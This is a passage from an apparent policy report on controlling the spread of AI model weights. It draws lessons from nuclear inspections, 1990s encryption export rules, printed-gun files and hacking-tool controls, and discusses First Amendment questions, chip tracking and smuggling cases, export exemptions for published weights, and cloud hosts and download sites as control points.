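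The check has gaps. A customer can look for a supplier that doesn't screen, and a laboratory with its own DNA synthesiser may not need a supplier. Screening also can't stop someone from growing more of a dangerous organism they already have, because that doesn't require another order.

AI has similar control points (places that use must pass through and where someone can check it). Companies that host models or sell chips can screen their customers. A site that offers weights for download is a weaker control point, because anyone who downloads them can give copies to everyone else. Such a site is more like a DNA company that mails a living culture than one that sells a short piece of DNA.

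### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

Several AI leaders have called for an international agency modelled on the IAEA. Baker's study makes a careful case for learning from nuclear inspections, but it considers only rules on training large models with many specialised chips. It proposes inspecting the chips and using mechanisms built into them, but not tracking finished models.

Within that scope, Baker finds that the main difficulties, including secrecy, resemble ones that nuclear inspectors overcame. During inspections under the New START treaty, soldiers opened the front of a missile but put a soft cover over the warheads, so that foreign inspectors could count them without seeing their design. AI inspectors would need a similar way to check what a chip has been doing without learning a company's secrets, and engineers would have to develop it first.

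Baker also recommends starting with a limited system that governments can expand. In the early 1960s, IAEA inspections covered only research reactors, and governments would have considered unannounced visits an unacceptable violation of their sovereignty. Unannounced visits are now an important part of the system.

False declarations can still help, because a government that has to report details must invent more of them. Syria said it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as filtering acid. This inconsistency helped support the IAEA's conclusion that a building Israel had bombed was very likely a secret reactor.

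AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary, rejects the analogy for three reasons. First, AI has many more uses than nuclear technology, which supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. Second, AI has no essential ingredient that a few countries can withhold. Chips come closest, but smugglers have moved advanced ones to China, and other countries may eventually learn to make them. Third, even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the value of AI increases gradually with its performance.

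The second objection is the most serious for released models, because a group of suppliers can't withhold a file that is already public. The third is less damaging than it looks. A nuclear inspectorate has to catch almost every diversion because a single bomb matters so much. If the value of AI does increase gradually, a tracking system that misses some chips or copies could still be worth having. As with recall, the exception would be a model so dangerous that even a few copies were too many.

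#### Is there a line between civilian and military use?

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, accept that nuclear technology and AI both need scarce physical inputs, but argue that only nuclear technology has a sharp line between peaceful and military use. Vaynman and Volpe take nearly the opposite view of nuclear technology, rating its peaceful and military uses as hard to distinguish. They quote a 1963 American intelligence estimate that the early stages of a plutonium weapons programme were "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program".

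The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, so inspectors can't learn much from the equipment. But they can sample the uranium and measure its enrichment. The reactor at Bushehr uses uranium enriched to 4.5 per cent, while weapons-grade uranium is usually about 90 per cent. No similar measurement of an AI model's weights can show whether someone will use it to design drugs or poisons, because the same model may do both.

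Hickey (2024) argues in *The GPT Dilemma* that the difficulty of monitoring AI changes over a model's life. He applies Vaynman and Volpe's framework separately to a model's inputs, its capabilities, the products built on it and their deployment. Military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart at every stage, but computing power is the most promising thing to monitor. A finished model is much harder to monitor, since a model that helps doctors make diagnoses can be adapted for treating casualties on a battlefield.

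This suggests that Vaynman and Volpe's single rating for AI is too simple, because a large training run is much easier to monitor than the finished model. Baker and AI Frontiers disagree mostly about how well anyone could control training. Neither offers a way to track a model after its release, and Klyman and Piliero think "very little can be done" by then to prevent its spread.

### When detection comes too late

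Daley considers an agreement in which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a certain size. The chips, power supply and cooling for such a run are hard to hide, so inspectors might well discover an undeclared one. But Daley writes that if they discover it only after the developer has trained and copied the model, they will know about the run but will have had no warning.

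Nuclear inspectors usually have more time to catch a theft than anyone tracking AI models would. The IAEA schedules inspections every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material, so that it can detect diverted material before anyone could turn it into a bomb. Critics say that modern enrichment is too fast for this schedule. An AI model is ready to use as soon as training ends, and copying a terabyte of weights over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 13 minutes.

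Daley therefore wants monitoring during the training run, a quick procedure for investigating suspicions, and consequences that both countries agree on beforehand. Even then, better algorithms could let a developer produce a dangerous model with a run too small to require declaring. The agreement also wouldn't cover copies of models that developers had already released.

More monitoring could also expose secrets. Records of power use and chip failures could reveal a laboratory's plans or a country's military capacity, and AI makes it easier to extract this information. Countries may respond by sharing less data, which makes it harder to tell whether they are complying.

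How much doubt to accept is partly a political decision. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that neither number came from the science of detecting explosions. The two countries never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

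Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states might do better to limit what people do with AI than to limit who has it. Klyman and Piliero give a precedent from hacking, a skill no treaty could have kept countries from learning. In 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi promised not to use cyberattacks to steal intellectual property. An agreement like this doesn't require anyone to find copies of a program, but others can detect a violation only after it has done some harm. It also binds only governments, so police would still have to deal with private users who had downloaded a model.

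## What happened when states tried to control encryption and digital designs?

States have also tried to control things that, like model weights, consist only of information. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of encryption software. In 2013 it told a company to take down its designs for a plastic gun, and later that year it agreed with 40 other countries to control exports of hacking tools. Companies mostly obeyed these rules, and the encryption rules kept strong protection out of many ordinary products for years. Determined individuals could usually get the software or the designs anyway.

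### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. American law long treated strong encryption as a munition, so exporting it required a licence from the State Department. In June 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program that gave ordinary computer users strong encryption for their email. Other people posted it on the internet, and copies soon spread abroad.

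US customs officials opened a criminal investigation in 1993 into whether the release of PGP had been an illegal export. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging Zimmermann. The threat of prison may have discouraged other programmers, but PGP kept spreading throughout the investigation.

PGP's supporters also found a lawful way to export the program. The rules covered software on disks but not printed books, so the supporters published PGP's source code (the text that programmers write) on paper. For a 1997 version, more than 70 volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and corrected the errors. This took over 1,000 hours, or about six months' work for one person. The resulting copy supplied everyone outside the United States.

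Software companies had more to lose and followed the rules. For much of the 1990s, they could generally export mass-market products only with keys of up to 40 bits, so Netscape offered a browser with 128-bit keys in the United States and one with 40-bit keys abroad. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez found a 40-bit key in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. At the same speed, finding a 128-bit key would take 2^88 times as long, or about seven trillion trillion years.

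The limit therefore greatly affected people who used whatever came with their browser, including Americans who downloaded the international version because it was easier to get. Some of the damage outlasted the policy. In 2015, researchers found that more than a third of encrypted websites still accepted the old export-strength keys, which let attackers break into some visitors' connections.

Foreign competition was a major reason the US government relaxed its export controls on encryption. Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries in 1999, at least 167 of which used strong algorithms. American companies were losing sales because of the controls, yet anyone who looked for strong encryption could still get it. In January 2000 the government let companies export mass-market encryption of any strength to most countries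 after a one-time review.

Lawsuits added to the pressure. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, recounts how Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, asked the State Department for permission to publish an encryption algorithm called Snuffle. It refused for both the source code and the academic paper describing it. Bernstein sued and won in a district court, then won again in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). But the Ninth Circuit then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew its opinion.

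Rozenshtein writes that the State Department settled with Bernstein before the rehearing. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* instead reports that the government loosened its rules, the court dismissed the appeal in April 2000, and Bernstein challenged the new rules until 2003. On either account, the most famous ruling that treated code as speech has no legal force.

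By the time PGP crossed the border, the policy had failed to keep strong encryption from foreign governments and careful criminals. If the aim was instead to keep most foreign communications readable for a few more years, it worked fairly well, but it left everyone who needed protection from thieves less secure.

### Printed guns

Defense Distributed, a Texas company run by Cody Wilson, released the files for a 3D-printable pistol called the Liberator on 5 May 2013. According to *3-D Printing and Firearms Revisited*, the State Department demanded on 8 May that Wilson take them down, along with the files for nine other printable gun components. The department argued that posting the files amounted to exporting technical data about weapons.

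People had already downloaded the Liberator more than 100,000 times in two days. The Washington Times (2016) puts the figure at "hundreds of thousands" before the department made contact, perhaps because it counts the company's other designs too. Wilson removed the files from his own servers but said removing them from public access entirely "might be an impossible standard" (Smithsonian Magazine, *3D Printed Gun Plans Are Going to Be on the Internet*). The file-sharing site The Pirate Bay refused to take them down, and other sites were still offering them three years later.

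The department had acted within three days, much faster than Meta's first known takedown notice for LLaMA, and it still acted too late.

Defense Distributed sued, but an appeals court declined to suspend the rules while the case continued (*Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State*, opinion by Judge Davis, 2016). In 2018 the government settled by agreeing to let the company publish, but another federal judge blocked online distribution nationwide. A rule issued in January 2020 moved most of these files to the Commerce Department's looser export controls. The rule took effect after an appeals court lifted a separate injunction in April 2021, according to Thompson Hine's *Transfer of 3D Printed Gun Technology and Software to the EAR* (2021).

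*Departments of State and Commerce Issue Final Rules Amending Export Regulations* explains that the new rule requires a licence to post a file online only if the file is "ready for direct insertion" into a machine that makes a gun or its frame, so it doesn't cover design files that need more preparation.

#### New Jersey's approach

New Jersey tried to control gun design files within its own borders. Judge Krause (2026) writes in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* that after the state's attorney general threatened legal action in July 2018, Defense Distributed stopped offering downloads and mailed customers USB drives and memory cards instead. That November, New Jersey made it a crime to distribute such files to anyone in the state who lacks a gun manufacturer's licence. When the company resumed online distribution in 2020, it screened visitors and excluded unlicensed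 people in New Jersey and everyone outside the United States.

So the state changed how an identifiable supplier behaved, even though the supplier was in Texas. It couldn't do the same with anonymous sites or people passing files to friends.

The same New Jersey statute makes it a crime to print a gun without a manufacturer's licence, wherever the file came from. Governments have increasingly focused on the guns themselves and the people who sell or possess them. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the US Supreme Court upheld a federal rule that treats some kits of gun parts as firearms, so sellers must add serial numbers and run background checks. The Australian state of New South Wales went further by making it an offence to possess the digital files. In October 2026, San Diego County sued a company that makes plastic filament for 3D printers over its marketing ties to printed guns (Edwards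 (2026), in *San Diego County Sues Filament Maker Over Its 2A Ties*).

Laws against printed guns have an advantage over laws against their design files, because they target the thing that can directly hurt people. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Defense Distributed's lawyers, Blackman and Flores (2026), stress that making a gun also takes software, hardware, materials and human judgment. They use this to argue against restricting the files, but each requirement is also a point where a state can intervene. However, police may find a printed gun only after someone has used it, so laws against the guns rely heavily on deterrence.

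### Hacking tools

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods, which each member then controls under its own law. In December 2013 the members added tools connected with "intrusion software" to the lists, after reports that European companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents.

Under the definition, intrusion software had to be designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections, and it had to extract data or make a program run instructions from outside. The members controlled the products used to create, deliver or operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They didn't control the software itself, because a victim who carried an infected phone abroad might then have become an exporter.

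Security researchers objected that their own work met this description. A researcher who finds a flaw often writes a working attack to prove the flaw is real, then sends the details to a software company in another country. Requiring a licence for that exchange could leave the flaw unrepaired for months. The US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rules in May 2015 and received almost 300 comments, many of them critical. That year, Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo, citing the legal complications.

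The United States asked the other members for changes. In December 2017, the members exempted technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyberattacks, and narrowed the wording on operating tools. The American rules took effect only in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement, with a broad exception for most legitimate cybersecurity exports.

Export controls on spyware have had some effect on commercial sellers. Italy revoked the general export licence of the spyware company Hacking Team in 2016, and in 2023 German prosecutors charged four former managers of FinFisher with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence. But licensing prevents only sales that the exporting government opposes. Israel, which isn't a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement but applies similar controls, licensed exports of NSO Group's Pegasus spyware to governments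 that used it against journalists.

The controls also exempted software in the public domain, so anyone could still download free hacking tools. This exemption spared many researchers from applying for licences, but it meant that the regime could slow only the trade in secret tools. American export rules treat published model weights in a similar way.

### How model weights compare

The table compares typical examples of each kind of information. Individual products vary a lot.

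| | Encryption software | Printed-gun files | Hacking tools | AI model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File size | About a megabyte for early PGP | Usually megabytes | Usually kilobytes to megabytes | Gigabytes to about a terabyte |
| Skill and equipment | An ordinary computer and some patience | A printer, materials and assembly skills | An ordinary computer, often with expert skills | A laptop for small models, a rack of chips for the largest |
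| Cost of a substitute | Low, because the mathematics is public | Low for a hobbyist designer | From almost nothing to millions of dollars for a rare flaw | Very high at the frontier, much lower for a derivative |
| Obsolescence | Slow | Slow | Fast once someone repairs the flaw | Fast at the frontier, slow for some uses |
| Physical step before harm | No | Yes | Usually no | Only for some harms |

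An ordinary internet connection can carry a terabyte of model weights, so file size limits export less than it might seem. Exporting the weights as a printed book would be impractical, because at 3,000 characters a page they would fill more than 300 million pages.

The difficulty of making a substitute matters more. Any competent programmer could write an encryption program from published papers, so the United States couldn't have controlled the supply even if it had stopped Zimmermann. But only a few organisations can train a frontier model from scratch, so persuading one of them not to publish its model could keep the public from having an equivalent for some time, unless a competitor published one.

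Delaying a release also matters more when the technology soon becomes outdated. If a model is worth using for two years before better free ones replace it, a one-year delay removes half of its useful life. The same delay removes only 5 per cent for an encryption program that people use for 20 years. But outdated models can still do harm, as offenders' continued use of Stable Diffusion 1.5 shows. Hacking tools can also remain useful for years. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied about 200 attacks based on secret flaws and found in 2017 that they stayed usable for almost seven years on average. Once a flaw becomes public, a software company can repair it and make the attack useless on updated machines, but no similar repair can protect the world against a model's general abilities.

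AI weights are harder to control in two other ways. A gun file mainly produces one thing, so a legislature can describe what it wants to ban, but the same model may translate letters, write software and help a fraudster. A rule covering every model that could help a hacker would have the same problem as Wassenaar's definition, but much worse. People can also alter a model to do something its developer never tested, whereas an altered gun design still produces a gun, which remains subject to gun laws.

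AI is more like printed guns when the harm requires a physical step. Someone who learns from a model how to make a biological weapon still needs materials and equipment, and suppliers can check orders for them. With fraud, abusive images and most hacking, the computer may be the only thing to seize.

### Does the First Amendment protect publishing weights?

In the United States, a law against publishing model weights would have to comply with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts ask whether the amendment covers an activity and, if it does, whether the government has a good enough reason to restrict it. People who say that "code is speech" often treat these two questions as one.

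The encryption cases were mostly about source code, which people can read. In Bernstein's case, the appeals judges relied on evidence that cryptographers used source code to explain ideas precisely and to check each other's work. They expressed no opinion on machine-readable object code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code in general. The court compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate.

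Governments can sometimes restrict code even when it counts as speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the law targeted what the code could do rather than any idea it expressed.

#### The 2026 ruling on gun files

In February 2026 Krause and two other judges of the Third Circuit rejected the idea that the First Amendment automatically covers code. In their view, code differs from music because it can carry out a task by itself, which a written score can't do. They found a closer match in cases about aeronautical charts, which courts have treated as technical products, like a compass, even though the charts contain information.

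The judges said that a court should consider five things:

- the technical nature of the code
- how people use it
- who is communicating with whom through it
- what purpose it serves
- what, if anything, it communicates

Defense Distributed lost because it hadn't described its files well enough for the judges to apply this test. The company had declined the district court's offer to let it add details. The judges therefore didn't decide whether gun files can be speech. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) argued that the ruling nonetheless improved technology companies' chances of winning protection for their code, since it confirmed that some code qualifies.

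Most model weights would probably do badly on this test, because people mainly use them to make a computer produce answers. Rozenshtein had reached a similar conclusion two years earlier, pointing out that even a skilled engineer can't understand a model by reading its weights. Trevino and Nikolich (2026) also argue in *Securing the Weights* that sharing weights is conduct, not speech.

Developers would still have some good arguments. Researchers learn from weights by analysing them with computers, so a release meant for scientific study might qualify even if the same file, released as a product, did not. Rozenshtein rejects the comparison with scientific data because people mostly use weights to run models. He accepts that a restriction could violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model, much as a ban on a video game would, but adds that most people use hosted models and don't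 need the weights. That reply is weaker for someone who wants a model that no provider offers, or who can't safely send private documents to a provider.

The reason for a restriction would matter too. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that AI models' output is speech and that the government shouldn't decide which answers they may give. If that is right, a ban on publishing models that express certain political opinions would be much harder to defend than a ban on publishing models that help people make biological weapons, even though both would restrict only weights.

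#### The appeal to the Supreme Court

Blackman and Flores asked the Supreme Court in August 2026 to overturn the ruling. They argue that courts should consider what code does only when judging whether a restriction is justified, not when deciding whether the First Amendment applies. They also describe the gun files as "mere information stores" that do nothing by themselves. A developer could say the same of model weights, which are useless until another program loads them. But the argument may be too broad, since much ordinary software also needs another program to run it.

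If the petitioners won on this point, the government would have to justify a restriction on weights under a test called intermediate scrutiny. It would have to show that the restriction served an important aim unrelated to suppressing speech, was no broader than necessary, and would actually reduce the harm. Because weights are easy to copy, the last requirement could be a serious obstacle. The government could plausibly argue that blocking a dangerous model before release would help, but it would have a much weaker case for punishing one website when dozens of others already offered the file.

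Requiring a licence before publication would raise the separate objection of prior restraint, which Mark and Scher also make against limits on access to models. The judges in Bernstein's case objected that export officials had too much discretion and that applicants lacked adequate safeguards, such as prompt review by a court. Lawmakers could write deadlines and a right of appeal into a licensing scheme for weights. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech but thinks any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. This seems sensible, because including them would be a small burden compared with losing the whole system in court.

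In September 2026 the Supreme Court told New Jersey to respond to the petition by 26 October. Edwards (2026), in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*, notes that a single justice can make such a request, so it doesn't mean the court will take the case. If the court does, it could rule only on the petition's other question, whether the lawsuit belongs in Texas or New Jersey, and leave the status of code undecided.

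## Can chips, hosts and platforms be watched instead?

Running a model takes a computer, and most people also depend on a company to rent them one, host the model file, list the app or process a payment. Governments could therefore watch chips and companies instead of models, whatever the courts decide about publishing weights. This is promising for training, because a large run needs more chips than anyone can easily hide. Use is harder to watch, because although companies can cut off their customers, someone who has a model that fits on their own machine may never need these companies again.

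### The arithmetic of training and use

The usual estimate of the number of operations (single additions or multiplications) in a training run is:

C ≈ 6ND

N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. For each token, the model multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a total, which takes 2N operations. Calculating how to improve the weights takes about twice as many, or 4N.

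Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (2024) has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

Meta used up to 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for the run. At 400 trillion operations a second per chip, roughly what Meta achieved, it would take about 69 days. The chips alone would draw about 11 megawatts. Both the electricity company and the chip seller would notice a customer that large.

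Generating text needs only the 2N operations per token. A million tokens, or about 750,000 English words, takes 2 × 405 billion × 1 million ≈ 8 × 10^17 operations. Training takes about 47 million times as many. The ratio would be the same for a smaller model trained on the same amount of text, because the number of weights cancels out.

A model's users together may still do more computing than its developer did to train it. With Llama 3.1 405B, they would pass the training total after generating 47 trillion tokens. But they would do this on many machines over several years, so no single machine would stand out.

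Memory usually limits a private user more than arithmetic speed does. A model with 120 billion weights, compressed to 4 bits per weight, fills about 60 GB, and some laptops have 128 GB. The machine has to read every weight it uses to produce each token. If the model uses all its weights each time, a laptop that reads 500 GB a second can produce at most about eight tokens a second, a little faster than most people read. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b can run much faster because it uses only about 5 billion of its weights for each token. Llama 3.1 405B would need about 200 GB even at 4 bits, and the largest open models need several times more.

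Watching chips can therefore limit how much someone does with a model more effectively than it can limit who has one. A laptop producing 20 tokens a second makes about 1.7 million a day, which is plenty for one person. But a fraudster who wants to hold 10,000 conversations at once has to buy or rent a lot of hardware, and the supplier might ask why. Limiting scale hardly helps if one good answer is enough to cause the harm.

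### Finding out where the chips are

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare AI chips to uranium in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They want governments to monitor chip shipments, keep inventories and add location features to keep the chips from terrorists and small hostile states. They treat protecting unpublished weights as a separate task that calls for better information security. This division is sensible because knowing where every advanced chip is would not reveal who has a copy of a model.

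A chip can prove roughly where it is by answering a message quickly. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, so if a server in Singapore gets the reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 1,000 km. That excludes China, because even the island of Hainan is almost 2,000 km away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make the signal travel faster. The check depends on the key staying inside the chip.

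The US Chip Security Act, which lawmakers introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify where exported AI chips are. The options include building inspections, company statements and signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, recalled that Nvidia representatives had told him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this".

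Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to requests for comment, so this is only one side's account of the conversation. Still, Nvidia already sells a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres, and it has confirmed that the tool could indicate which country a chip is in. Chips can evidently be located when the customer cooperates, but it is less clear how well the method works when the owner is a smuggler.

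#### The evidence of smuggling

In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed out that one of its systems weighed nearly two tonnes. That makes the system hard to carry by hand, but freight companies move heavier things every day. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) recounts that on 3 December 2026 Huang told a Senate committee he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips in them.

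Five days later, US prosecutors unsealed an indictment accusing a Chinese electronics executive of conspiring to divert servers to China for the company Megaspeed (PBS News, *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips*, 2026). They charged three executives in all, adding to earlier allegations about computers made by Super Micro (Oreskovic, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*, 2026).

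In another case, from March, prosecutors accused two Americans and a Chinese national of plotting to send 600 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $170 million, to China (Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*). That is more than $280,000 each, so the 600 are probably servers with several chips in each. These cases are allegations and include only the schemes that investigators discovered, so they can't be used to estimate what share of chips is smuggled.

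The defendants in one case allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to move labels from one machine to another. An inspector who arrived on a known date and only counted boxes might not have noticed. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the bill permits "periodic" audits as one method of verification but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice. Rehman has no legal training, but nuclear inspectors adopted unannounced visits because sites can prepare for scheduled ones.

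#### The law in December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026, a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of Super Micro (Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026)). The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the government would spend only about $12 million on it through 2031, if Congress appropriates the money.

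Supporters then attached the measure to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, agreed on 3 December (Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The text released on 8 December requires businesses to track their chips and gives Congress power over advanced chip exports. A former White House official who had read it said it would also ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, reported that the House could vote that week.

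Tracking may take some time to start. The version that the committee approved in March gave the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a basic mechanism. The department had two years to assess stronger mechanisms, and up to two more to require any it chose. Companies would also have to report any failure to confirm that a chip was still where it should be, including signs of tampering. This is useful because a smuggler who stops a chip from reporting its location would give officials a reason to look for it.

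That version covers chips exported to or moved within foreign countries. It wouldn't track a chip that stays in the United States or reveal what any chip is computing. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. Depending on the design, such a licence could let a government stop a chip from working, which a location check can't do. Licensing would also give the issuer a lot of power over lawful users, and chips already in use might not support it.

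### Models that need fewer chips

Girish Sastry and colleagues argued in 2024 that computing power is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", and that a few companies control its supply. In *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery (2024) accepts this for the largest models, but warns that this argument could lead governments to overlook smaller models. He lists five threats under the acronym SHADOW.

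- **Small models** can have dangerous abilities without needing much computing power.
- **Hidden models** are ones that nobody has reported to the authorities or licensed where the law requires it.
- **Augmented models** become more capable after training, for example when someone connects them to other software.
- **Decentralised processes** spread the computing over scattered machines, so that there is no single large site to find.
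- **Open-weight models** spare their users the expensive training altogether.

Small models are a growing problem because developers keep finding more efficient methods. Kembery cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of language ability halves every 8.4 months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in a little over two years, below a legal threshold set at 10^26. Over five years, the computing power needed would fall about 140-fold. But the estimate's 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 13 months, so the five-year reduction could be anywhere from about 25-fold to 2,500-fold.

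Kembery also cites a projection that the cost would fall a thousandfold in five years, since hardware gets cheaper too. On that trend, training a model as good as the best of 2024 would cost about as much as a family car in 2029. He warns that progress could stall at some unknown limit. Most people who want such a model won't need to train one, because they can download it.

Decentralised training is still far from frontier scale. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens, using machines on three continents. By the formula above, that took about 6 × 10^22 operations, or roughly one six-hundredth of what Llama 3.1 405B needed. Scattered machines spend a lot of time exchanging data, so hiding a frontier run this way would be slow and expensive. Fine-tuning a released model takes much less computation, so it can be hidden without spreading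 the work across distant machines.

#### How soon the frontier reaches a home computer

Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the best models that could run on a single top gaming card, which then cost about $2,500, matched the most advanced models of six to twelve months earlier. If that lag still holds, people will be able to run a model comparable to Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, on a home computer by the middle of 2027.

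The wait may be longer for some abilities. Epoch AI noted that developers of small models may tune them to do well on benchmarks, and a small model has less room to store obscure facts. A long task, in which a model works for hours with other software, takes far more memory and time than a quiz. The comparison is also limited to the best open models that fit on one card.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points to the same efficiency gains as a weakness in chip controls. It accepts that the controls have limited Chinese companies' computing power, but they didn't stop DeepSeek from building highly competitive models. According to a Just Security essay from August 2026, export controls "may buy time" but are unlikely to succeed once innovation has spread worldwide through open weights and fine-tuning.

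### The export exemption for published weights

In January 2025 the Commerce Department created an export category, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced models. It covered models that took at least 10^26 operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. Llama 3.1 405B took fewer, so the category would not have covered it even if Meta had kept its weights private. The category also excluded every model whose weights count as "published" under the export regulations, as WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains. Whether an open-weight release counts as published can depend on its licence. Meta's first LLaMA might not have counted, because Meta offered it only to approved researchers.

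Oddly, the exemption would let a company publish a secret model's weights for the whole world without a licence, though it would need one to send the same weights privately to a single customer in a restricted country. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that this leaves most open-source development outside the controls. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos but Major Questions Remain* gives the practical reason for the exemption, that nobody can contain published weights. This is a good reason not to pursue people who already have a copy, but a weaker one for exempting the original decision to publish, when a rule could still make a difference.

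The department isn't currently enforcing the category. Yet in June 2026 it required a licence for foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whose weights had never left Anthropic's control, while anyone abroad could download a published American model.

Closing the exemption would have serious drawbacks. An essay in Just Security argues that developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would defeat the purpose of an open release and do little to prevent domestic misuse. The White House has also opposed the idea. In August 2025 its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, suggested that the United States should export open-weight models rather than restrict them (Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025)).

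In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, the lawyer Joe Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control once they publish weights, but maintains that export controls can still work at "the right chokepoints". Before publication, the obvious chokepoints are the training chips and the developer that holds the weights. After publication, a government has to find a company that users still depend on. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* likewise argues that the debate has focused too much on hardware and too little on cloud services, identity systems and monitoring.

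### Hosts, sites, stores and payments

The companies that users depend on differ a lot in what they can see.

| Control point | What it can see | Where users can go instead |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud host that rents out chips | The customer, the bill, the number of chips and the amount of traffic | Their own hardware, or a host that asks fewer questions |
| Cloud host that runs the model | The same, plus requests and answers | A private copy |
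| Download site | Files, descriptions and uploaders' accounts | Other sites, or direct file sharing |
| App store | The app and its developer, but often not the model behind it | Websites, or software installed directly |
| Payment firm | The seller and the amounts | Other processors, cryptocurrency or free tools |

#### Cloud hosts

A cloud company is likely to notice a customer who rents 16,000 chips for two months, but it has little reason to notice one who rents a single chip for an afternoon. It would have to look inside the rented machine to learn which model that customer is running, and it has usually promised to keep the machine's contents private.

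A host that runs the model itself can do much more. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen customer credentials to reach OpenAI's image models on its Azure cloud, then resold the access to people making abusive images. A court allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation. Two months later, Microsoft named four of the alleged developers, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It could trace them partly because the requests had gone through its own servers. The group's customers could have avoided those servers by running an open-weight image generator on their own computers, though many presumably paid because they didn't know how.

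Some harmful services rely on a small number of hosts. In 2025, the publication Indicator examined 85 websites that use AI to make fake nude images of real people. Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery to 62 of them. If both companies refused such customers, most of the sites would have to move and would probably lose some speed and reliability, but they would still have the models.

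A government can also use hosts to control who uses restricted chips. A Chinese company that can't import a chip may be able to rent one in another country over the internet. According to Shepardson and Freifeld, the December 2026 defence bill would require the Commerce Department to introduce licensing for remote access to AI chips. Cloud companies would then have to verify their foreign customers' identities, but a customer could still conceal its identity by renting through a company in a permitted country.

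#### Download sites

Download sites have access to the files themselves, so they are the best place to look for a known model. They can identify exact copies by their hashes and focus on the few accounts that do much of the repackaging.

Users have moved banned models from one site to another. In May 2025 Civitai banned models made to depict real people, under pressure from new laws and payment firms. People had used many of these models to make sexual images without the subject's consent. By July, 404 Media reported, users had uploaded about 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. The ban still made the models harder to find by chance, because Civitai had displayed them in a gallery with sample pictures.

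#### App stores

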